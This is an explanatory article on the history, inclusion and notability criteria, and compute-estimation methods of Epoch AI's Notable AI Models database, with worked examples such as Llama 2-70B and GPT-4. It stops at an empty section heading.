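# Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database: history, criteria, estimates and use

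## From a volunteer spreadsheet to a public database, 2021 to 2026

Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database is a public record of machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, maintains the database and lets anyone reuse it with credit. Each row lists one model's name, developer and release date. Where figures have been published or can be estimated, it also lists the model's size, the amount of computation used to train it and the amount of data it learned from. The oldest entries date from the early 1950s. By mid-2026 Epoch AI counted more than 3,500 models in all. It labels a minority of them "notable" for reasons such as heavy citation or wide use.

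GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, illustrates the database's three main quantities. It has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which for GPT-3 was on the order of 10^23 FLOP. One FLOP is one floating point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, but in the database FLOP always measures the amount of work done. Training dataset size is the number of distinct data points a model learned from, so text that it reads twice counts once. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* prescribes counting words for a language model, images for an image classifier and time steps for a system that learns by trial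 and error. GPT-3's training dataset contained hundreds of billions of words.

The choice of these three things came from research on scaling. Work at OpenAI in 2020 showed that language models improve in a regular way as parameters, data and compute grow, and Epoch AI's *Trends in Machine Learning* gave that regularity as the motive for the institute's core research. Theory could not settle how much each factor contributes to progress. The alternative, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), was to collect many cases and study the trends.

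### The appeal on LessWrong and the first 139 systems

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, to help extend and correct a rough spreadsheet of parameter counts for just over 100 systems. They acknowledged that parameter count was hardly the most important thing to know about a model, but it was easy to estimate.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that parameter counts are misleading for some designs. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. Google's Switch Transformer, which has this design, has more than a trillion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them on a given input, whereas GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion every time. A chart of parameter counts therefore places Switch far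 above GPT-3, although Switch does much less computation per input. Gwern had the same complaint about embeddings, tables that give each word or category its own list of numbers. These tables may hold billions of parameters, but each input uses only a handful. Gwern suggested plotting FLOP, or perhaps FLOP per parameter. Sevilla agreed that this made sense.

In June 2021, Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón nonetheless published parameter counts for 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, as far as they knew the largest public dataset of its kind. In an accompanying analysis, Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, they included the warning about mixture-of-experts models and conceded that training compute and dataset size were arguably better indicators. They said they hoped to add both.

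They found that model size had doubled every 18 to 24 months in all domains from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, after which language models began to grow much faster. The release is inconsistent about the new doubling time, giving 3 to 5 months in one place and 4 to 8 months in another. They described the shorter figure as an eyeball estimate. They saw no jump around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to spread quickly.

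One reader cautioned that the language result might reflect a shift in the largest experiments from games to language, since game-playing systems have few parameters for the compute they use. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier often credited with starting the deep learning boom, but took almost 100,000 times as much compute to train. If the reader was right, the chart could show a sudden jump in model size even though compute had grown smoothly.

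The authors acknowledged several biases in their selection. They had favoured academic papers, because companies publish less about commercial systems. They had also favoured recent work, papers in English, systems they "personally found interesting or impressive", and vision, language and games over areas such as speech recognition or self-driving cars. Papers that stated a parameter count were more likely to be included, and some of those were written to test how large a model could be. This last bias seems the most serious, since it inflates the parameter counts on the chart.

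The project was small. Sevilla had a European research grant, the Spanish effective altruism community had provided a space to start it, and Girish Sastry, who had co-written an OpenAI study of compute in older systems, gave early advice. The authors had gone through hundreds of technical papers and expected to have made mistakes, so they offered readers $5 for each error or missing system they reported, up to $600 in total.

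### Three eras, and OpenAI's 3.4 months

The first major use of the data came eight months later, when Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled training compute figures for 123 "milestone" systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. To qualify, a system needed a learning component, experimental results and some advance on the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major improvement on earlier results, or deployment in a notable setting. The authors used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onward, which had not had time to collect citations. They counted compute for the final training run only, because researchers seldom report the compute used in earlier trials.

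The authors then plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date and fitted straight lines. A straight line on such a plot means steady exponential growth, and its slope converts directly into a doubling time. If compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, it doubles every 12 × log₁₀(2) / *g* months, so a slope of 0.6 means a doubling about every six months. To see how far errors might matter, they refitted each line on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, multiplying every compute figure by a random number between one half and two. Sevilla and colleagues reported these doubling times:

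| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Growth before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This estimate rests on 19 systems spread over nearly six decades. The change of pace around 2010 is the most robust finding, and starting the new era in 2012 instead barely affects it.

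The separate large-scale trend is much less certain. It begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in late 2015, and consists of systems from large companies that used perhaps a hundred times more compute than their contemporaries. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" first picked these systems out by eye, then found a statistical cut-off that reproduced the choice, 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same date. Looser cut-offs lengthened the large-scale doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. But the paper lists more than a dozen systems that could reasonably fall on either side of the line, and its conclusion says the researchers were "not confident" in the distinction.

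These results disagreed with a widely circulated figure. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, based on about 15 systems from 2012 onward. That rate produces the 300,000-fold increase OpenAI reported for the period, whereas a doubling time of 5.7 months would have produced an increase of about 1,900-fold.

Most of the disagreement between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's doubling times came from the four additional years of models in Epoch AI's data. Sample size explained little of it, although Epoch AI stressed that its dataset was roughly ten times larger than OpenAI's. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's window, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, they had 31 systems and a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's estimate. Excluding the large-scale systems raised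 it to 4.5 months. Extending the window to February 2022 raised it to 5.7 months, whether or not the large-scale systems were included.

Among systems released after December 2017 alone, training compute doubled every 4.5 months, so compute grew faster in each part of the period than over the whole. This is because the trend line for the earlier systems ends near 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later ones starts near 5 × 10^19, about twenty times lower. That drop makes a single line fitted to both groups flatter. The drop is presumably due in part to the Go-playing systems clustered at the end of OpenAI's window, which used very large amounts of compute.

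Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017, or whether a second trend had split off in late 2015 and OpenAI had mixed the two together. They preferred the second explanation, partly because companies had begun to spend far more on a few projects, and partly because the single trend had failed as a forecast. An earlier analysis by Alex Lyzhov had found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, the increase over those three years should have been more than a thousandfold.

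Under either reading, the measured trend depends on which models are in the sample. Training compute for the 13 game-playing systems in the dataset has an estimated doubling time of 4.5 months, but the range is wide enough to include a decline. Among models that set a new record for compute, growth from 2015 to 2022 is noticeably slower than before if two versions of AlphaGo are included, and close to the earlier pace if they are not. According to the paper, a much larger dataset would include more little-cited papers with small budgets. Recent ones are easier to find than old ones, so the doubling time before 2010 would probably come out slightly longer.

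The same caution applies to later estimates from the expanding dataset. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling roughly every five months. This estimate covers only frontier language models, a narrower group than the milestone systems of 2022.

### From Google Sheet to AI Models dataset

Sevilla and colleagues asked other researchers to credit nine people for the data behind the 2022 paper. The data was still in a Google Sheet, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), which later had one tab for all systems and another for the notable ones. In its final version, the sheet credited 20 employees and collaborators. They included the 2021 release's three authors; Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn, who all co-wrote the three-eras paper; and later arrivals such as Ben Cottier, David Owen,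 Robi Rahman and Josh You.

In 2023, staff standardised organisation names, so that "Google Inc" and "Google Research" both became "Google", and began linking adapted models to their base models. They also planned to add 1,000 more systems. On 22 January 2024, according to the edit history in the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch replaced the Google Sheet with a database in Airtable, an online service, where a model's row could link to separate tables for organisations, tasks, chips and benchmark results. Owen and Rahman wrote the guide, and Rahman managed the database. Outside volunteers could still propose models through a public form, but the manager reviewed each proposal first.

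The institute also renamed the collection the Epoch AI Database on its website, although the guide still used "PCD" (parameter, compute and data) in places.

The name soon changed again. Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded the launch of a new site, "Data on AI", on 19 June 2024, which presented two datasets. At launch, Epoch AI counted over 800 notable models in one and over 180 large-scale models in the other, defining "large-scale" as at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about the level of GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reported that the large-scale collection had passed 200 by October 2024. The two totals overlap because large-scale models that were also notable appeared in both datasets.

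Epoch later merged its notable and large-scale datasets into a single AI Models dataset. The documentation covered only notable models until 22 July 2025, and has since covered every model Epoch records. Notable and large-scale models are now subsets of the dataset, as are "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The rest includes models that staff found while researching other subjects, such as AI for biology. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) put the merged total at over 2,000 models, and by 18 September 2025 Epoch put it at over 3,000.

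The figure of 800 covered only notable models, while the later totals of several thousand include all models, so the difference between them does not show growth in a single count. The totals also vary between pages because Epoch does not update them all together. In the summer of 2026, the documentation listed "over two thousand" models while the Epoch AI dataset page listed over 3,500, and in September a summary of the institute's work listed "3,200+". The downloadable file, which Epoch updates daily, is a better source for an exact number.

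Much of the search for new models no longer depends on volunteers. A program searches the web each week for new releases, and staff add others by hand. They aim to enter major models within two weeks of release, and they add the rest during occasional literature reviews.

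## Which models get in, and which count as notable

A model must pass one test to enter Epoch AI's database and a much harder one to be labelled "notable". *Inclusion*, the section of Epoch AI's documentation on selection, sets three conditions for entry: there must be reliable evidence that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must have a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database held 3,731 models in late November 2026, of which 1,128 (30%) were notable.

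The training requirement is newer than the other two. In the 2024 guide, Epoch AI instead required an entry in every mandatory field, of which contributors had to fill in only the model's name and publication date. When a developer releases many versions of one model, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute, and may add others that are notable in their own right.

### The criteria for notability

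A model needs to meet only one of six criteria:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.
- It has more than one million monthly active users.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest.
- It has an equivalent level of historical significance.
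- Epoch AI's staff judge it at least as notable as the models that meet the other criteria.

Once any model has cost more than $100 million, the cost rule's 1% clause sets a higher bar than its $1 million clause. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student's profile of the downloadable files, reported that the highest cost estimate in the database in March 2026 was about $388 million. By that estimate, a new model had to cost about $3.9 million to qualify under the rule. Epoch AI does not specify whether an older model is compared with the most expensive model of its own time or of today. Outsiders can seldom check whether a model meets the rule, since only 225 of the 3,731 models have a cost estimate.

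The state-of-the-art criterion calls for more judgement. The usual evidence is a leading score on a "recognised" benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare models). A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, if three or more research groups have submitted at least ten results between them, or if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has published a paper with the benchmark as a key result. A model can therefore become notable by leading a fairly obscure test, as long as staff think the task matters.

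Staff may also accept other evidence, such as a good study of user preferences. They accepted GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, based on a comparison with other models on a weather database that is not a benchmark. The historical significance criterion covers models that shaped later work without being the best at anything, as many early neural networks did. The discretionary criterion is even looser. Epoch AI's example is a model that falls short of the top score on an important task but offers an unbeaten trade-off between performance and cost.

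Epoch AI illustrates the rules with examples. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper on DeepMind's Atari-playing program, qualifies easily because it documents its learning model well, has more than 5,000 citations and advanced autonomous game playing. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC), which Marvin Minsky built in 1951, has no paper of its own, but it is included because other sources confirm that it existed, and it is notable as one of the first neural learning systems. Minsky's doctoral thesis, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, is also historically significant, but it is left out because it is purely theoretical and has no trained model to record.

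The remaining case is *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which studies how performance changes with scale. Epoch AI rejects it because it has few citations, used small models and did not aim for state-of-the-art results. These reasons justify denying it the notable label but not excluding it from the database, since its models were real and trained, and more than two thirds of the models in the database are not notable either. The example is probably left over from when the documentation covered only notable models.

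### How the definitions have moved

Epoch AI has changed its thresholds, and it has not changed them everywhere at once.

| Date | Page | Citations needed | Cost criterion | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Database guide | Over 1,000 | None | No such label |
| September 2025 | Main data page | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million | Top 10 by compute |
| June 2026 | Documentation | Over 5,000 | Over $1 million or 1% of the costliest model | Top 10 |
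| July 2026 | Main data page | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million | Top 10 |
| October and November 2026 | Main data page | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million | Top 5 |

A model with 2,000 citations and no other distinction is therefore notable under the criteria on the main data page but not under those in the documentation. Epoch AI still listed the lower citation threshold on the main page on 23 November 2026. That page is also inconsistent about the cost criterion, which one answer includes and another omits.

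The changelog does not show when Epoch AI raised the citation threshold. As of May 2026, it had three entries, the last from July 2025, and none mentioned citations. The guide that Epoch AI last edited in February 2024 did not include a cost criterion, but by October of that year Epoch AI listed high training cost among the grounds for notability.

Epoch AI's main page gave the cut-off for frontier models as the top 10 on 28 July 2026 and the top 5 on 8 October. The list may not have changed much. Malik counted 137 frontier models in March 2026, under the top-10 definition, and Epoch AI counted 138 in November, under the top-5 definition. Halving the cut-off should have removed many models, and eight months of new releases would have had to replace them almost exactly. It seems more likely that Epoch AI corrected the description to match a rule it was already using.

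These criteria matter when comparing counts over time, particularly because Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends the notable subset for data analysis. The database had over 800 notable models in June 2024, 981 in March 2026 and 1,128 in November 2026. New releases account for only part of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add entries almost daily, including older models newly identified as notable, and update citation counts at the start of each month. A model from 2019 can therefore cross the citation threshold in 2026, which raises the count for 2019.

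Comparing years within a single download is safer than comparing a new count with an old one. The files list the criteria each notable model meets and give citation counts for 40% of all models, so an analyst can at least apply one citation threshold throughout. The choice of file also affects the count. Malik found only 906 of the 981 notable models in the file that is supposed to contain every model.

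### The 10^23 FLOP threshold and the April 2024 search

A model counts as large-scale if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, regardless of its citations, users or benchmark scores. That much compute cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 cloud prices, so cost alone would not make a model just over the threshold notable.

In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You describe how they searched for every model above the threshold, starting with benchmarks and repositories. On Papers With Code, a site that matched research papers with their code and test results, they examined the leading model on every benchmark with more than 100 results, and every model with at least a billion parameters. On Hugging Face, where developers share models, they searched for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also checked several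 leaderboards, including two that rank models on Chinese-language tests.

To find developers who get little coverage in English, the researchers searched the web in 15 other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Korean and Hebrew. For each language, they entered three to six AI keywords in the most popular search engine and looked at the top 100 results for each keyword. Chinese media were especially productive, and Baidu searches for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models that the researchers had not known about. Literature searches found nothing that the other methods had missed. The 2021 and 2022 samples came largely from papers, so this is some reason to suspect that a similar method would now overlook many commercial models.

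The search found 81 models with confirmed compute above the threshold and another 86 that might exceed it. Those 86, including Claude 3 and Sora, dated from 2022 or later, and their developers had published too little for an estimate. Rahman and colleagues removed candidates that had fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion data points, or that were fine-tuned from other models, and inspected the rest by hand.

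Organisations in the United States had developed 43 of the 81 confirmed models, those in China 19 and those in the United Kingdom 6. Eight other countries accounted for 10 more, including one from South Korea, whose count of notable models was later disputed. The remaining three came from multinational collaborations. Companies had built 71 of the models and universities two. Sixty-nine were language models, and another five handled both language and images.

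The British figure shows how much a country's total can depend on how models are assigned to countries. All six models came from DeepMind, whose models Rahman and colleagues classed as multinational from April 2023, when it merged with Google Brain. Epoch AI still gave the United Kingdom six large-scale models in October 2024, but gave it 41 by September 2025. A change in how Epoch AI assigns Google DeepMind's models probably explains the increase, since new British developers could hardly have added that many in eleven months.

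The public could download the weights (trained parameters) of 38 of the 81 models. Twelve of these open models came from China. Of the 38, 86% used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, just above the threshold. The largest, Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Almost half of the models above the 10^23 FLOP threshold were therefore open, but a threshold of 10^25 would have excluded every open model.

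The report's summary gives 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but its main text gives two. Two fits the rest of the evidence. The main text lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, then nothing at that scale until Google's chatbot Meena and GPT-3 in 2020. In October 2024, after adding some more models, Epoch AI put the running total by 2020 at only five. Eleven may be the running total at the end of 2021, since adding the 21 models from 2022 gives 32, Epoch AI's later total for 2022.

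Our World in Data, which charts global statistics, uses yet another starting point. Its *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) begins in 2019 and so omits the two AlphaGo programs, although its *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) included 2017. The reason for the later start is unclear. The annual chart also counts a model once for each domain it belongs to, so adding up the domains overstates the total.

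### Counts above the thresholds, and regulation

The number of models above 10^23 FLOP has grown quickly, though most of the published totals mix confirmed models with possible ones.

| Date | Confirmed | Confirmed and possible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | 167 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 221 |
| May 2025 | not given | at least 324 |
| March 2026 | not given | 501 |
| November 2026 | not given | 521 |

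The last two figures come from the same database field, and the increase between them is oddly small. Epoch AI flagged only 20 more models in those eight months, while the whole database grew by nearly 500. A lull in large training runs seems an unlikely explanation, because many developers can now carry out a run of 10^23 FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the threshold. Staff may have less reason to look for models so far below the frontier, or less information about them.

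Fewer than half of these models are notable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that 156 of at least 324 were notable, and that only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. In March 2026 Malik found that 157 of the 491 models in the large-scale file were also in the notable file. An analyst who counts models above 10^23 FLOP using only the notable file will therefore miss more than half of them.

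The list of models above 10^25 FLOP is shorter and rests on less evidence. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first. Epoch AI has since identified 33 models that it believes exceed that threshold, and 22 more that it thinks fall below it but cannot confidently rule out. To find them, staff reviewed releases from seven companies with enough hardware, popular large models on Hugging Face, and any model that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. Eight of the 33, including o1 and Veo 3, have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. The list stops at releases from mid-2025, so the current number must be higher.

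Regulation is one reason people want these counts. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold that covers a handful of models in one year may cover hundreds a few years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median projection in 2025 was more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with a plausible range of 60 to 500.

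Epoch AI concluded that regulators would need either more capacity or a threshold that rises over time. The bar for the frontier label already rises, because the label depends on a model's rank at release. However, a company can calculate a planned training run's FLOP in advance but not the model's rank, which depends on what competitors do. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described a similar tension between adaptability and legal predictability in the EU. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but as of April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to one.

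### Coverage and delay

The database's completeness varies greatly by period and field. Epoch AI considers its coverage of language and vision models from 2018 onward the most thorough, with 1,801 and 536 models respectively as of June 2026. It rates coverage of the same fields between 2010 and 2018 as fair, with 131 and 152 models. The database had only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, and its coverage of methods other than deep learning is especially thin. Staff found most of those 215 models in textbooks and reviews, so an early system that nobody later wrote about is unlikely to appear.

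Specialised fields have weaker coverage even in recent years, and Epoch AI mentions audio generation in particular. When Malik sorted the March 2026 file by domain, 375 models had biology as their only label, 39 had robotics and 22 had audio. Those numbers probably reflect Epoch AI's research interests, which include biology, as much as the state of each field.

Some models cannot appear in the database because companies may train large models without announcing them, and some do not disclose which model a product uses. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT ran on Salesforce's own model or one from OpenAI.

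Epoch AI also adds some new models faster than others. According to its documentation, it aims to add the most prominent releases within days, though its main data page gives a target of two weeks. Less prominent ones may take months. After the 2024 search, Rahman and colleagues set up an automated search that covered five languages a month and was meant to find any model within three months of its release. Small models take longer to be labeled notable because they first have to gather citations or users, whereas the largest usually qualify immediately on cost or performance.

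The delay is visible in the annual totals. In the March 2026 file, Malik counted 946 models from 2024 but only 538 from 2025. A real fall of more than 40% in one year is hard to believe. Epoch AI had already met a milder version of the problem in its 2025 projections, where the number of notable models with known compute had declined slightly since 2021. It attributed most of that decline to gaps in the data but allowed that part might be real.

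## How the figures for a model are worked out

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so Epoch AI usually has to calculate it from whatever details are available. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is unusually well documented, and Epoch AI uses it to illustrate the database's fields.

### The entry for Llama 2-70B

The bibliographic fields give the model's name, authors, developer, country, release date, paper and citation count, which was 16,911 in November 2026. The training fields list 70 billion parameters, one pass through the data, and 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 1,728 hours, or 72 days.

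The entry lists training cost as one of the reasons the model counts as notable. The estimated cost is $1.1 million, just over the $1 million threshold on Epoch AI's main data page.

The training compute field covers the final model, including any pretrained model it builds on, but omits experiments and abandoned runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. Epoch AI has also found that final runs took less than half of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The field counts all operations equally, even though a chip can do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit arithmetic.

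Staff explain their reasoning in free-text notes. For Llama 2-70B, the notes contain two estimates of training compute:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hours | 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.118 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Operations | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

A token is a word or part of a word. The 0.40 is utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. The two results differ by 9%, and the entry's figure, 8.1 × 10^23, is about halfway between them.

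The entry also gives a utilization of 0.4192, which staff seem to have calculated from their own compute estimate rather than taken from a measurement. Dividing that estimate, 8.1 × 10^23 operations, by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed gives exactly 0.4192.

Epoch AI calculates power draw in a similar way, as its *Estimation* explains. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and then by a factor for cooling and other overheads that falls from 1.23 in 2008 to 1.08 in 2025. For Llama 2-70B, the result is about 800 kilowatts.

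### Counting operations and timing chips

The 6 in the operations estimate is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output, and each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, this means calculating how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. The token count includes repeats, so training on a dataset twice takes twice the compute of training on it once.

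The rule assumes that each token uses every parameter once. Convolutional networks apply the same parameters to many parts of an image, so staff count the connections instead. For a mixture-of-experts model, they count only the parameters active on a given token.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about utilization. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, but Epoch AI also cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

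ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an example of a hardware estimate. OpenAI disclosed that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. It did not disclose the number format. Staff assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company had trained the model in 2020, and the V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second in that format. They chose a utilization of 30%, the low end of their usual range, because only some network designs can take full advantage of the chip's fastest circuits. The estimate is:

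2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilization, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. A wrong guess about the number format can change the answer more. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the fastest circuits. Epoch AI thinks these missing details could change the answer by a factor of 4.

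Epoch AI used both methods on a few models for which it had enough information, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This is encouraging, though these models are presumably better documented than most.

Staff can also count operations layer by layer, as Epoch AI does for the larger version of the Transformer, the 2017 Google design on which most modern language models are based. The network has six encoder-decoder pairs, each with three attention sublayers, which relate words to one another, and two fully connected sublayers. By Epoch AI's count, each attention sublayer takes 2.6 million FLOP per token and each fully connected sublayer takes 17 million, so the six pairs take about 250 million. The final layer adds 61 million, for a forward pass of 310 million. Epoch AI triples that to include the backward pass, then multiplies by 7.5 billion tokens (300,000 steps of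 25,000 tokens) to get 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

The shorter rule gives a noticeably higher answer, 9.6 × 10^18, for the model's 213 million parameters and the same 7.5 billion tokens.

Most of the gap seems to come from an error in the layer-by-layer example. Each token enters an attention sublayer as a list of 1,024 numbers, but the calculation uses 64, the size of the smaller lists that the sublayer works with internally. Correcting this raises the attention figure to 8.5 million FLOP and the total to 9.3 × 10^18. The same error appears in Epoch AI's worked example for parameters, but the result there, about 210 million, is still close to the correct number because a second error offsets the first. The example counts three separate vocabulary tables, while the original model uses a single shared one.

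*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, puts the model's training compute at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, more than twice what either method gives. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied 3.5 days on eight chips by 9.5 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which is close to the chips' peak speed. If the operation counts are right, the chips actually ran at about 40% of peak, which is ordinary. A developer's own figure can therefore be less accurate than an outside estimate, depending on how the developer calculated it.

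### When the developer discloses little

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training compute. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous online post, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both numbers may come from the same leak, so their close match does not confirm either one.

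Other estimates start from a single piece of information. For Mistral Large, staff divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get the chip time. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Staff raised this to 1.0 × 10^25, the reported figure for the earlier Inflection-2, because the newer model performed better. That reason seems weak, since newer models often perform better with less compute. The adjustment moved Inflection-2.5 up to the EU's threshold.

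When there is too little information for any of these methods, staff may infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. They then find the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and take the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o.

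A curve fitted to older models tends to overestimate the compute of newer ones because training methods improve. Staff therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and did not apply them to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models. They also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which can score higher by doing more computation while answering a question.

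Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and predicting their figures from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low, while the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The "known" value for Llama 3 is itself an operation count rather than a disclosed figure.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are unsuitable for studying how performance depends on compute, because they already assume that relationship. The estimated models would sit close to the fitted curve by construction, making the relationship look tighter than it is. A model that had used its compute unusually well or badly would look average. Epoch AI includes a field for the estimation method so that analysts can filter these models out.

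GPT-4.5 may be a model of this kind. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At roughly 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the listed figure. Epoch AI considered its evidence on the cluster and duration stronger than its evidence on FLOP. If the hardware figures are right, the benchmark-based figure is too low because GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than the models used to fit the curves.

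### Confidence levels

Each entry has a confidence level, which Epoch AI redefined in June 2024 as a 90% interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" figure, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of about 30 of a "Speculative" one. Epoch AI omits the 90% on its main data page, so readers could mistake the intervals for hard limits.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's newer guidance on choosing a confidence level. An estimate would be Confident if, for example, a technical paper stated that the model trained on 30,000 H100s for 45 days, Likely if it came from a detailed leak or an engineer's remarks on a podcast, and Speculative if it was based on other models with similar capabilities.

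A factor of 30 is large enough to make many rankings unreliable. Suppose two Speculative models have estimates of 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 90% interval runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 for the first and from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 for the second. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 36% chance that the model with the lower estimate used more compute. For two Confident models with the same estimates, the chance is about 12%. Two Speculative estimates would have to differ by a factor of about 130 for their order to be 95% certain. Errors that both estimates share, such as the same wrong assumption about utilization, would partly cancel and make the ranking more reliable.

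An entry's confidence label applies to whichever of its parameter count, training compute and dataset size is least certain, so a model labeled Speculative can still have an exact parameter count.

### Review, corrections and checks against reported costs

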